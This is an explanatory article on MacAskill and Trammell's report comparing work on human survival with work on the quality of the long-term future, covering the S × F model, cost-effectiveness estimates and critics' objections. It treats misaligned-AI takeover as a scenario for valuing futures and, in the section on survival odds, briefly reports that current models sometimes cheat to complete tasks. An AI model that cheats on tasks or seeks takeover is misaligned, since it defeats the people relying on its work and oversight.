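# "The Basic Case for Better Futures": comparing work on human survival with work on the quality of the future

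## The survival and flourishing model and its assumptions

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* is a report by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell (2025). It is about whether people who want the very long-term future to go well should try to make sure that humanity has one or try to make that future better if it comes. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, published the report on 3 August 2025 as a supplement to MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025). MacAskill and Trammell conclude that improving the future humanity gets if it survives deserves at least roughly the same priority as improving its chance of surviving.

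People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, were already comparing these two kinds of work. In March 2025, Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, opened a week of debate on the movement's online forum on the motion that extra work does more good by lowering the chance of extinction than by raising the value of futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill (2025) announced the essays that August in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, and wrote that altruists who think about the future tend in practice to choose survival. The supplement gives both sides a common formula.

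### Three ideas behind the model

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action with a 50% chance of producing an outcome worth 10, and otherwise producing nothing of value, has an expected value of 5.

Longtermism is the view that the best actions are those with the best expected effects on the very long-term future. MacAskill and Trammell rely on the version in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. The argument rests largely on how many people might live in the future. Suppose the future holds 10 billion people per century for a million years. Even a 1 per cent credence in a trillion beings per century for 100 million years multiplies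 the expected number of future lives by about a hundred, while a 50 per cent credence in no future lives at all only halves it. The large scenarios, which lie far in the future, therefore dominate the average.

The third idea is Maxipok, a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe either ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently ruins most of what such life could have become. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They state it more precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe.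 The rule is most plausible if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, an assumption they call Dichotomy.

MacAskill notes in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of Forethought's series, that accepting the model does not commit a reader to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. He also allows for other moral considerations, such as special obligations to people alive now, which generally favour work on survival. The model leaves these out and covers only the part of ethics concerned with improving long-run outcomes.

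### From expected value to S × F

The derivation begins by cutting time in two at the year 2100:

EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

A longtermist can compare actions by the second term alone, since an action that is near-best overall must be near-best there too.

Next, MacAskill and Trammell condition on survival. Write C for "humanity survives this century" and read the upright bar as "given that":

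EV(future) = P(C) × EV(future | C) + P(not C) × EV(future | not C)

"The Basic Case for Better Futures" assigns a value of 0 to the total extinction of Earth-originating life and a value of 1 to a best feasible future. At this stage, "not surviving" means that something has happened by 2100 that locks in a future of value 0. The last term is then zero by definition, so the expected value of the future is P(C) × EV(future | C), where C is survival.

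Surviving until 2100 does not guarantee surviving afterwards, so they split the remaining term again. Write L for survival through later centuries, by which they mean a very long stretch such as the next billion years (surviving for ever is probably impossible):

EV(future) = P(C) × P(L | C) × EV(future | C and L) + P(C) × P(not L | C) × EV(future | C and not L)

The second line of this sum covers worlds in which civilisation gets through the present century and is lost in a later one. If almost all expected value lies in the far distant future, those worlds contain almost none of it, and the authors drop the term. Three factors are left:

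EV(future) ≈ P(C) × P(L | C) × EV(future | C and L)

The middle factor is the chance of lasting through the later centuries after getting through this one. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing anyone does now changes it, which makes it the same number for every action under comparison. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number cannot change which option is best, or how many times better one is than another, so they divide it out and call the result EV′:

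EV′(future) ≈ P(C) × EV(future | C and L)

Once they have replaced "survival" with a technical notion, survival*, they name the first factor S, for Surviving, and the second F, for Flourishing:

EV′ ≈ S × F

Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80 per cent (S = 0.8) and the expected value of the future after survival is 10 per cent of the value of a best feasible future (F = 0.1). Then EV′ = 0.08, or 8 per cent of the value of a best feasible future. If the chance of surviving later centuries were one half, the expected value before dividing by that chance would be 0.04, but the figure for every rival action would also halve. MacAskill says numbers like these are close to his own views.

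F is an average, so very different beliefs can produce the same F. An F of 0.1 could represent certainty of a future one-tenth as good as the best feasible one, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of something barely better than nothing. The scale is also linear. MacAskill points out that going from a 50 per cent future to a 60 per cent one counts for as much as going from 0 to 10 per cent.

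### Why survival has an asterisk

Taken literally, "a future of value 0" is an awkward dividing line. A takeover by misaligned AI (AI systems whose goals differ from those people intended) would, on many moral views, lead to a very poor future, but not one worth exactly nothing. Humanity would then count as having "survived", and preventing the takeover would count as work on F. Nearly everything else longtermists now do would also count as work on F, leaving hardly anything on the survival side of the comparison.

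MacAskill and Trammell therefore count more outcomes as failures. Humanity survives* this century if nothing happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future of *near*-zero value. They use two thresholds to make this definition precise.

The top of the scale, with a value of 1, is a best feasible future. This is a future at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be, so that person sees a one in ten thousand chance of something better. Values above 1 are therefore possible. Because the benchmark depends on the person's beliefs, someone who comes to think that much better futures are feasible will report a lower F, even though nothing in the world has changed. For that reason, "The Basic Case for Better Futures" holds the benchmark fixed when comparing estimates of F before and after an action.

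The second threshold defines an outcome as near-zero if its value is between −0.001 and +0.001, on a scale where a best feasible future is 1. Dropping the non-survival term is now an approximation rather than exact by definition, but it makes little difference in the worked case because the term can be no larger than about 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, which is 0.25% of 0.08.

Under this definition, non-survival* is not the same as human extinction. If a superintelligent AI keeps humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas, but the rest of the future contains nothing of value, humanity has not survived*. If an AI takes over and produces a future worth 2 per cent of the best feasible one, humanity has survived*, even if every human is dead, and the loss counts as a low F. A future of astronomical suffering also falls under F, because its value is far below zero rather than near it.

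"The Basic Case for Better Futures" acknowledges that some of this sorting is unintuitive. It considers separating futures that humans control from futures they do not, but finds that line too blurry. The distinction also would not have fit the algebra, since a future outside human control need not be worth roughly nothing, and the paper holds that some people should be trying to make such futures better. It argues that survival* matches how people use the phrase "no existential catastrophe". On this reading, a strict follower of Maxipok would try to raise S and ignore F.

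### What the model assumes

Five assumptions carry the derivation.

- Value means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. This puts zero at the point where such life makes no difference, and so gives extinction the value 0. It also extends the model beyond *Homo sapiens*: AI systems count, and so would another species that evolved a civilisation after a pandemic had killed every human.

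- Value is roughly separable over time. Greaves and MacAskill explain the idea: overall value is the sum of near-future value and far-future value, and each depends only on what happens in its own period. Without it the first line of the derivation could not be a sum. It would fail on a view that judges history as a whole, for example one on which centuries of steady improvement are worth more than the same centuries in another order. MacAskill and Trammell need it to hold only approximately, between past centuries, this one and later ones.

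- Almost all expected value lies in the far future. The derivation uses this twice, once to set aside everything before 2100 and once to drop the worlds that survive this century and fail later. A reader who rejects longtermism will stop at the first line.

- Nobody can now affect the chance of surviving later centuries. This is what turns that chance into a constant that divides out. The authors concede that it is not strictly true, and think that relaxing it would help their side, because efforts to lower later risk would look more like work on F than like work on S. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that lasting security from existential risk, and not getting through one century, is what longtermists should want. MacAskill replied that high long-run risk lowers the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally. That is correct as far as the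 formula goes, since the later chance multiplies both factors, but it answers the objection only if present work cannot change that chance, which remains in dispute.

- F is positive. The derivation goes through without this, but the practical advice does not. A small increase in S changes EV′ by F times that increase, so if the expected value of a surviving future were below zero, making survival likelier would make things worse. MacAskill and Trammell assume a positive F and do not argue for it in setting out the model, and some readers doubt it.

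### What follows from multiplying

MacAskill and Trammell conclude from the form of the model, before putting in any estimates, that the project that does most for S is unlikely to be the project that does most for S × F. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated and there are many options, the option with the highest product is generally not the option with the highest value of either quantity. They cite Alexander (2018), *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, which gives the example of grip strength and arm strength. The two are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

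Take three imaginary projects of equal cost, starting from S = 0.80 and F = 0.100:

| Project | S afterwards | F afterwards | S × F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.100 | 0.0840 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.106 | 0.0869 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.108 | 0.0864 |

Project A is best for survival and project C is best for flourishing, but B has the largest overall gain. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits such a gain into two parts, which MacAskill and Assadi call the existential impact and the trajectory impact. The existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the old value of the future, which for B is 0.02 × 0.100 = 0.0020. The trajectory impact is the change in the future's value times the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, which for B is 0.006 × 0.82 = 0.0049. Together they make up B's whole gain of 0.0069. Somebody who counted only existential impact would choose A.

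Counting only S can also lead to harmful actions. In another of Forethought's examples, governments can form a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It also permanently increases authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilisation at all future times by 5 per cent. S rises from 0.99 to 1, but F falls to 0.95 of what it was, so the product drops from 0.99F to 0.95F. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government because it raises S.

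This shows that attending only to S is a mistake, provided that the available actions differ in their effects on F. If every feasible project left F almost unchanged, ranking projects by S × F would give the same order as ranking them by S, and Maxipok would be sound advice. So the remark about products is a weak objection to the view that no one can influence the quality of the future.

The S × F model counts equally against putting all effort into survival (S) and putting it all into flourishing (F), and it is compatible with spending nine-tenths of all effort on either. For small changes, the gain from an action is roughly F × (change in S) + S × (change in F). When F is well below S, a percentage point of flourishing is worth more than a percentage point of survival, but the formula has no term for how much work it takes to gain a point of either. MacAskill and Trammell have to estimate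 that separately to reach a view about priorities.

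## The authors' case that flourishing matters as much as survival

MacAskill and Trammell move from the formula to priorities by comparing two problems, surviving and flourishing, on scale, neglectedness and tractability. People in effective altruism often use this test. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of a problem. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to it, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. Multiplying the three gives a rough idea of how much good the next dollar would do.

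### Scale

Whether survival (S) or flourishing (F) matters more depends on what counts as an equal step in each. One option is to compare equal percentage points. A one-point increase in F is then worth S/F times as much as a one-point increase in S. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, it is worth 8 times as much. Raising S to 0.81 increases the product S × F from 0.080 to 0.081, while raising F to 0.11 increases it to 0.088.

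The alternative is to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. S falls short of 1 by 1 − S, and a 1 per cent cut in that shortfall gains 0.01 × (1 − S) × F. The same cut in the shortfall of F gains 0.01 × (1 − F) × S. Dividing the gain from F by the gain from S gives

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]

This is the odds of S divided by the odds of F, if one reads F as a probability. In the example the odds are 4 and 1/9, so the ratio is 36. MacAskill reaches the same ratio by comparing complete solutions to each problem. Removing every risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, while making every surviving future a best feasible one would gain 72 per cent. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would gain as much as removing every risk to survival.

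MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional measure, which the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt used in his mathematical version of the framework. He defined tractability as the share of a problem that extra resources would solve, so scale has to be the value of solving a given share for the two to multiply properly. The choice of measure matters because 1 per cent of the shortfall is 0.9 of a point of F but only 0.2 of a point of S. Someone who thinks that a point of either is equally hard to gain should use the ratio of 8, or use 36 and divide it by 4.5 to account for the lower tractability of flourishing.

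MacAskill and Trammell offer three pairs of estimates as a reasonable range:

| S | F | Value of a point of F relative to a point of S | Gain from a 1% cut in 1 − S | Gain from a 1% cut in 1 − F | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

The two gains in the last row are corrected from the paper's 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are 100 times too large but have the right ratio. The authors lean towards the upper end of the range and put the scale of flourishing at about 100 times that of survival.

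MacAskill suggests that anyone who takes the extreme ratios seriously may end up with an expected ratio above their median one. The average of the three ratios is indeed about 3,400. But someone who maximises expected value should average the gains before dividing them. If the three rows are equally likely, the average gain from work on F is only about 12 times the average gain from work on S, because almost all the value of work on survival lies in the row where F is 0.5. (This assumes that a best feasible future is worth the same in each row.)

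The argument about scale needs F to be low, and MacAskill defends a low F in two essays written with the researcher Fin Moorhouse, "No Easy Eutopia" and "Convergence and Compromise". They define a eutopia as a future at least 90 per cent as good as a best feasible one. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, summarise the first essay (finm is Moorhouse's name on the forum). They treat the value of a future as a product of many factors, such as how society treats digital minds, how it allocates space and whether it prefers a small, very happy population or a vast, less happy one. A bad mistake on one factor can then lose most of the value, and so can several moderate mistakes, since five factors at 60 per cent each leave only 8 per cent. On moral views where value rises in proportion to resources, a near-best future also has to put almost all the reachable galaxies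 to some very specific use. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might deliberately bring about such a future. People who reflect from different starting points will probably not all arrive at the same moral view, and those who learn the correct one may not want to act on it. Trade could recover a great deal of the value. For example, one group might turn the Milky Way into a pleasant, familiar utopia and leave the other galaxies to people who want as much wellbeing as possible. But a few powerful people could shut out the views that matter, and groups that carry out threats against each other could destroy much of the value. MacAskill once put F below 1 per cent. These arguments raised his estimate to around 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

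An F that low conflicts with MacAskill and finm's own intuitions. They call one future twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as the other for certain. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with hardly any suffering. If this utopia is worth less than a tenth of a best feasible future, people ought to give it up for a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Both authors feel strongly that they should keep the utopia, but they conclude that the feeling is mistaken. A reader who trusts that feeling will put F much higher. With S at 0.8, raising F to 0.5 lowers the ratio from 36 to 4.

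### Successor species and aliens

Preventing human extinction may also be less valuable than it seems, because another civilisation might settle space instead. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. In the model, this makes S higher than people usually suppose. If the chance of a successor civilisation were 60 per cent and its future would be as good, on average, as humanity's, preventing a pandemic that kills every human but spares other animals would secure only 40 per cent of the value it appears to.

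They put the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos, if no intelligent life from Earth did, at about even. To work out what that does to F, let f be the expected value of the future and f* the value of a best feasible one, both calculated as if there were no aliens, so that F = f/f*. Let A be the fraction of humanity's would-be resources that aliens would use, in expectation, if Earth-originating life were absent. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations split contested resources evenly and use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. They subtract fA/2, the value that the aliens lose by sharing, from both parts of the fraction:

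F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

Subtracting the same amount from the numerator and denominator of a fraction below 1 makes the fraction smaller. With f = 0.1, f* = 1 and A = 0.5, F falls from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

The top line should be lower still on the authors' own definition of value. If A = 1, aliens would have used everything humanity would have used, and just as well, so Earth-originating life adds nothing to the value of the universe. The expression gives f/2 instead because it doesn't subtract the half of the contested resources that humanity gives up. Subtracting that as well leaves f − fA, so with A = 0.5 preventing extinction is worth half of what it seemed. The authors therefore understate their case by making this error.

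Takeover by AI is different because an AI that killed everyone and filled space with worthless structures would also take the aliens' share of resources, making its effect on the universe worse than nothing. Strictly, this would count as humanity "surviving" with a negative future. To avoid winning the argument by reclassifying work against AI takeover, MacAskill and Trammell move the zero point for this comparison to a takeover by non-sentient AI that spreads and makes something valueless, such as paperclips. From that zero, f − fA/2 is correct, since the aliens lose half their resources either way. The possibility of aliens or a successor species therefore weakens the case for preventing pandemics much more than the case for preventing this kind of takeover. MacAskill and Trammell also make a disputed argument about scale, that worlds in need of rescue tend to have poorer futures.

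### Neglectedness

The US government estimates that Americans will pay around $10 million per statistical life to reduce their risk of death. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country is worth about $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion for roughly 340 million people. MacAskill and Trammell put the total at "over $1 trillion" and use it to measure latent demand for survival. They do not expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect part of this demand to turn into money and political attention as the danger from AI and engineered pathogens becomes clearer.

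MacAskill and Trammell see nothing comparable behind most work on flourishing. Hardly anyone cares how future people will use resources outside the solar system, or whether a misaligned AI that kills everyone then produces a somewhat better future than it might have. The authors doubt that showing these problems matter would attract large resources. Authoritarian rule is an exception because people fear it for their own sake, but very few people work on preventing military coups that use AI. Longtermists have also neglected flourishing, while work on AI safety and biological risks has grown. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, counting money and labour and adjusting for quality.

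In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who now works for Forethought, estimates that about ten people work specifically on achieving a near-best long-term future. Bentham's Bulldog grants that many others, such as people who campaign for justice, may raise the odds of such a future without aiming at it. Counting everyone who defends democratic institutions would make flourishing look far less neglected. MacAskill and Trammell answer that a crowded area can still contain neglected problems, and that the comparison should be between the best options within each area.

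### Tractability

MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for flourishing fails, it is probably because flourishing is hard to work on. One reason is the same lack of demand that makes it neglected. People already want to survive, so telling them that their lives are in danger may be enough to make them act, whereas they may first have to be persuaded to care about flourishing. Some will resist, for example because welfare rights for AI systems would go against their interests. A single company, foundation or country can also do more alone to improve the chances of survival, for example by stockpiling protective equipment, building bunkers or paying for research on aligning AI. Work on AI rights or the governance of space mostly needs regulation, often across borders.

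Another objection is that it may be too early to work on flourishing. Many of the questions will arise only well into an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. By then AI will also be able to do much of the thinking about these questions, and early human efforts may prove irrelevant or have effects nobody foresaw. MacAskill and Trammell reply that some work would be worth doing even after a 90 per cent discount, and that some opportunities close early. They concede more to the worry that the work will not produce results before superintelligence arrives. AI safety took many years to become a field, and they think work on the most neglected parts of flourishing looks comparatively better if AI with general human-level ability is at least three years away. Those three years have become harder to count on, since METR's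 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

"The Basic Case for Better Futures" responds that tractability does not vary all that much between problems. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem, and that the baseline share is 10 per cent. One doubling would then completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. On a problem ten times less tractable than the baseline, a doubling would solve 1 per cent, so 10 per cent progress would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times the resources. Most problems that look tractable at all should fall between these two, so their tractability should differ by no more than a factor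 of about 100. The exceptions are problems nobody could solve even in theory, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems nobody has any plan for attacking.

The argument is hard to reconcile with MacAskill and Trammell's later estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. If survival is at the baseline of 10 per cent progress per doubling of resources, the pessimistic end of that range implies 0.1 per cent for flourishing. Ten per cent progress would then take a hundred doublings, or about 10^30 times the resources, which is effectively impossible. They call tractability the least certain of their three estimates.

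"The Basic Case for Better Futures" gives other grounds for hope. When hardly anyone has worked on an area, no one knows how tractable it is, so people should give some credence to its being fairly tractable, at least enough to justify finding out. Flourishing also has many distinct parts, and it is unlikely that none of them can be improved. Few people have a stake yet in who owns distant star systems, so sensible proposals might meet little opposition. People can also start now on early versions of later problems, for instance by working out which values to give today's AI systems or by settling rights over asteroid mining. Those rights may set precedents for much larger claims.

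The authors give the most weight to the history of AI safety. A decade before they wrote, someone worried about AI takeover could work for or donate to the Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and almost nowhere else. MacAskill and Trammell doubted that anyone could do much. Research then clarified the options, progress in machine learning made them more concrete, and people founded new organisations that could use staff and donations. Dozens of good ones now exist, and the authors expect work on flourishing to develop in a similar way. This is a real precedent, but it is only one, from a field that did well. AI safety could draw on people's wish to stay alive, which work on flourishing mostly cannot do. AI safety also took time to develop, and work on flourishing may not have that long.

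### What the estimates multiply to

MacAskill and Trammell conclude that work on flourishing is more neglected but less tractable than work on survival, and that these differences roughly cancel out. Suppose people spend $1 billion a year on survival and $100 million on flourishing, and that a given percentage increase in spending solves a tenth as much of the flourishing problem as of the survival problem. An extra $1 million would raise spending on survival by 0.1 per cent or spending on flourishing by 1 per cent. The percentage increase for flourishing is ten times as large but a tenth as effective, so the money would solve the same share of either problem.

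That leaves scale, where they favour flourishing by a factor of about 100. On their figures, the next dollar does about 100 times as much good if it goes to flourishing rather than survival. Combining the ends of their ranges gives anything from 10 to 1,000. These ratios are far larger than their conclusion, "the same ballpark", suggests. With a scale ratio of 100, the two causes would be equal only if flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than survival.

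MacAskill cites tractability as the reason he does not feel confident that flourishing is the higher priority. If returns are logarithmic, "at least in the same ballpark" fairly describes the best overall split of resources between flourishing and survival, though not where the next dollar should go today. The best split depends on scale times tractability. Neglectedness drops out because it only describes how far current spending is from that split. The authors' figures then imply spending between 1 and 10 times as much on flourishing as on survival.

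One critic of the series thinks MacAskill understates what his argument implies. If the value of the future is a product of hundreds of factors, an average future might be worth only 10^−20 of a near-best one, and work on flourishing would probably matter more than work on survival, however hard it was to make progress. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that if so many things have to go right, people will still get many of them wrong after any intervention, so making the future ten times better might only move it from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the optimum. Preventing a catastrophe, such as a permanent and erratic dictatorship, would be worth far more in a world that was otherwise going to get nearly everything right. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. Shulman's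 point is a good answer to the critic's figure of 10^−20, but it is a much weaker objection to an F of 5 or 10 per cent.

Bentham's Bulldog also goes further than MacAskill and Trammell, arguing that at the margin flourishing is the better cause. The blogger uses a small model with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future given survival, and every other future worth 1 per cent as much as a near-best one. The expected value of the future given survival, F, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the risk of extinction reduces expected value by a tenth of that, or 0.0109. Raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points would gain as much as removing the risk altogether. (Bentham's Bulldog gives 1.9 points, which understates the case.) The blogger guesses that a concerted research effort might shift the chance by a few points. The conclusion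 depends on that guess, which rests mostly on analogies, such as one with John Locke, who had great influence as one of the few people writing about how democracies could develop.

### Portfolios and personal fit

MacAskill and Trammell want a portfolio with significant work on both survival and flourishing, not for everyone to switch causes. They think personal fit will often decide which side an individual should choose. Work on flourishing suits people who are comfortable in a messy field with few settled methods, who can move between theory and very concrete work, and who take unusual ethical ideas seriously. Even those people will often find it hard to contribute. The most useful work at present is founding organisations and doing basic research on strategy, which make the area more tractable.

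They advise many others to build up skills or savings and wait for better opportunities. Private money is especially useful here, they say, because Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI takeover and pandemics, would not want to fund many of these areas. Waiting makes less sense the sooner superintelligence arrives, so this advice also depends on having those three or more years. They accept that many people are so poorly suited to the work that they will do more good in the established parts of existential risk reduction.

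## The case for keeping survival first

### How likely humanity is to survive

Humanity may be much less likely to survive this century than MacAskill and Trammell assume. Seth Herd, who works full time on aligning AI with human goals, made this objection in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* He argued that nobody who looks closely at the problem of controlling smarter-than-human AI can reasonably put the risk of disaster below 10 per cent. He also said that people become more pessimistic the longer they work on the problem, so their views should count for more than those of forecasters who have studied it much less.

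Another commenter, Arepo, asked for evidence. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter the field, and people who reject the arguments have little reason to publicise their views. Herd replied that he knew of no good citation and was relying on the many surveys and individual opinions he had read. He concluded that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so nobody should be confident that it will succeed.

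Ben West pointed out that MacAskill's argument does not require survival to be nearly certain. MacAskill had written that humanity may be closer to the "ceiling" on survival than to the ceiling on flourishing, and he confirmed that he meant only this comparison. He had also conceded in the post that the argument fails for readers with a very high "p(doom)", their probability of an existential catastrophe.

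According to the scale formula, that probability has to be high enough to bring S down to F, the point at which the ratio of the two odds falls to 1.

| Chance of not surviving | S | Ratio if F = 0.1 | Ratio if F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 891 | 99 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 216 | 24 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 47 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |

The first three rows use forecasts that MacAskill cited in August 2025. The 1 per cent came from a survey of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), the 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and the 16 per cent from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which is close to what S measures, while the other two are for human extinction alone. MacAskill's own forecast, made in May 2026, is for an even narrower event. He put the chance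 that Earth-originating life never spreads to the stars at below 1 per cent.

Will Aldred, who has worked full time in forecasting, doubted that superforecasters are much use on such questions. He argued that they cannot learn from their mistakes when a question takes decades to settle, and that someone who always predicts "no change" will have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens. David Mathers, a superforecaster, said that he had moved towards the pessimists' views but still put the chance of doom well below 50 per cent.

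Someone who doesn't know which of these people to believe can average their estimates of S. For a fixed F, the gains from both kinds of work are linear in S, so a person who gives equal credence to S = 0.9 and S = 0.1 should act as if S were 0.5. If F is 0.1, work on flourishing still has 9 times the scale of work on survival.

However, survival can take priority even when the ratio is well above 1. Suppose that, after allowing for neglectedness, an extra dollar solves a tenth as large a share of the flourishing problem as of the survival problem. Work on flourishing then takes priority at S = 0.8, where the flourishing problem is 36 times larger in scale, but work on survival narrowly takes priority at S = 0.5. Herd's pessimism therefore matters most to people who also doubt that flourishing is tractable.

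Some of the evidence since Herd's comment is more hopeful. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, notes that ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what a person wants from a short, vague request. When their goals differ from their users', the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete a task. This makes wholly alien goals less likely, but an AI can understand people's goals without sharing them.

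### Whether only extinction lasts

A big advantage in scale doesn't matter if nobody can make a lasting difference to F. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that people today can hardly ever predictably affect the world trillions of years from now. The effects of most actions fade, often within years and especially over centuries and millennia. Extinction looks like an exception because it is permanent. Mjreard, who voted in the 2025 debate that Tremlett organised, took the same view while accepting a linear scale of value. So a person can accept the whole S × F model and still work only on survival.

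Ben Millwood replied to Hutchinson that preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low. Otherwise humanity dies out a bit later, and the effect of saving it doesn't last either. People who expect the risk to fall often expect space settlement to lower it, because a single disaster could no longer reach everyone. But the distance between settlements might protect ideas and social structures just as well as it protects lives. Millwood still thought it reasonable to believe that only survival will last.

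One reason to keep survival first is that humanity survives if even one settlement lasts. If n independent settlements each have a probability p of dying out, they all die out with probability p^n, as Arepo pointed out under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. For five settlements with a one-in-ten chance each, that is 1 in 100,000. Values are more fragile because most of the settlements have to keep them. If each century a tenth of the settlements that still hold their founders' values abandon them for good, about half a per cent will hold them after fifty centuries.

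MacAskill thinks AI could almost stop that kind of drift. His essay "Persistent Path-Dependence", part of *Better Futures*, argues that decisions made soon, for example about AI or the governance of space, could make values and institutions permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Assadi, describes two ways this might happen. The first is to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level ability, enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, an AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload the originals to check that its goals had not changed.

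The second is the division of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first groups to claim star systems might then keep both the territory and their own values and forms of government indefinitely. Short-lived events could also matter if they come just before one of these changes. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, get AGI during that time and then be able to stay in power permanently.

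MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. If extinction has a probability of 1 to 4 per cent, lock-in could still be unlikely, and working on it helps only if people can influence what gets locked in. Hutchinson accepts that AGI could stop dictatorships from ending with the dictator's death, perhaps by uploading his mind to a computer. But she notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AGI would bring a lot of it. She also suggests that later, faster spacecraft could overtake the first ones, so an early claim to a distant galaxy might not be final. She admits that her intuitions about how hard it is to change the long run may be a poor guide to a world with superintelligence. Immortal dictators and claims to distant galaxies both depend on technology that nobody has built, so history is of little help in deciding who is right.

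The wash-out argument also rules out much of the usual work on survival. If only the extinction of civilisation has permanent effects, altruists should try to prevent that and nothing else. An AI that killed every human could still carry on civilisation, so on this view AI alignment would no longer be a priority. MacAskill and Assadi call this principle Max-PS, which is much narrower than Maxipok. Someone who wants to prioritise preventing both pandemics and AI takeover needs a different argument.

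### Whether futures are all or nothing

Dichotomy, the assumption that nearly all futures are close to the best or close to worthless, would be a reason to keep survival first. The precise version in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that no action can move the future out of those two clusters, so the only useful thing anyone can do is make the good cluster more likely. This supports Maxipok if people can change the chance of catastrophe and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. For example, if the best future were worth 1 and every good future at least 0.99, making good futures better could add at most 0.01.

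One argument for Dichotomy comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of possible value might later achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

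They also consider a more economic version of the argument. Suppose a person's utility is

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goals. If f levels off and g keeps rising in a straight line, a person who gets rich enough will spend nearly every extra dollar on moral goals, even if those goals mattered little at first. Future people may be astronomically rich. But some selfish desires do not level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People may also have the wrong moral goals. They might fill the galaxies with temples to their favourite god.

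Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If extra wellbeing adds less and less value, a happy society in one solar system might already be close to the best possible, and most futures in which humanity survives would be near the top. This works only if the limit is low enough that most of those futures get close to it, but high enough that the present world has not already done so. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a limit, since ten times as many beings in agony seems to be about ten times as bad. If badness has no limit, futures could fall anywhere between roughly zero and extremely bad, and making the bad ones less bad would matter a great deal.

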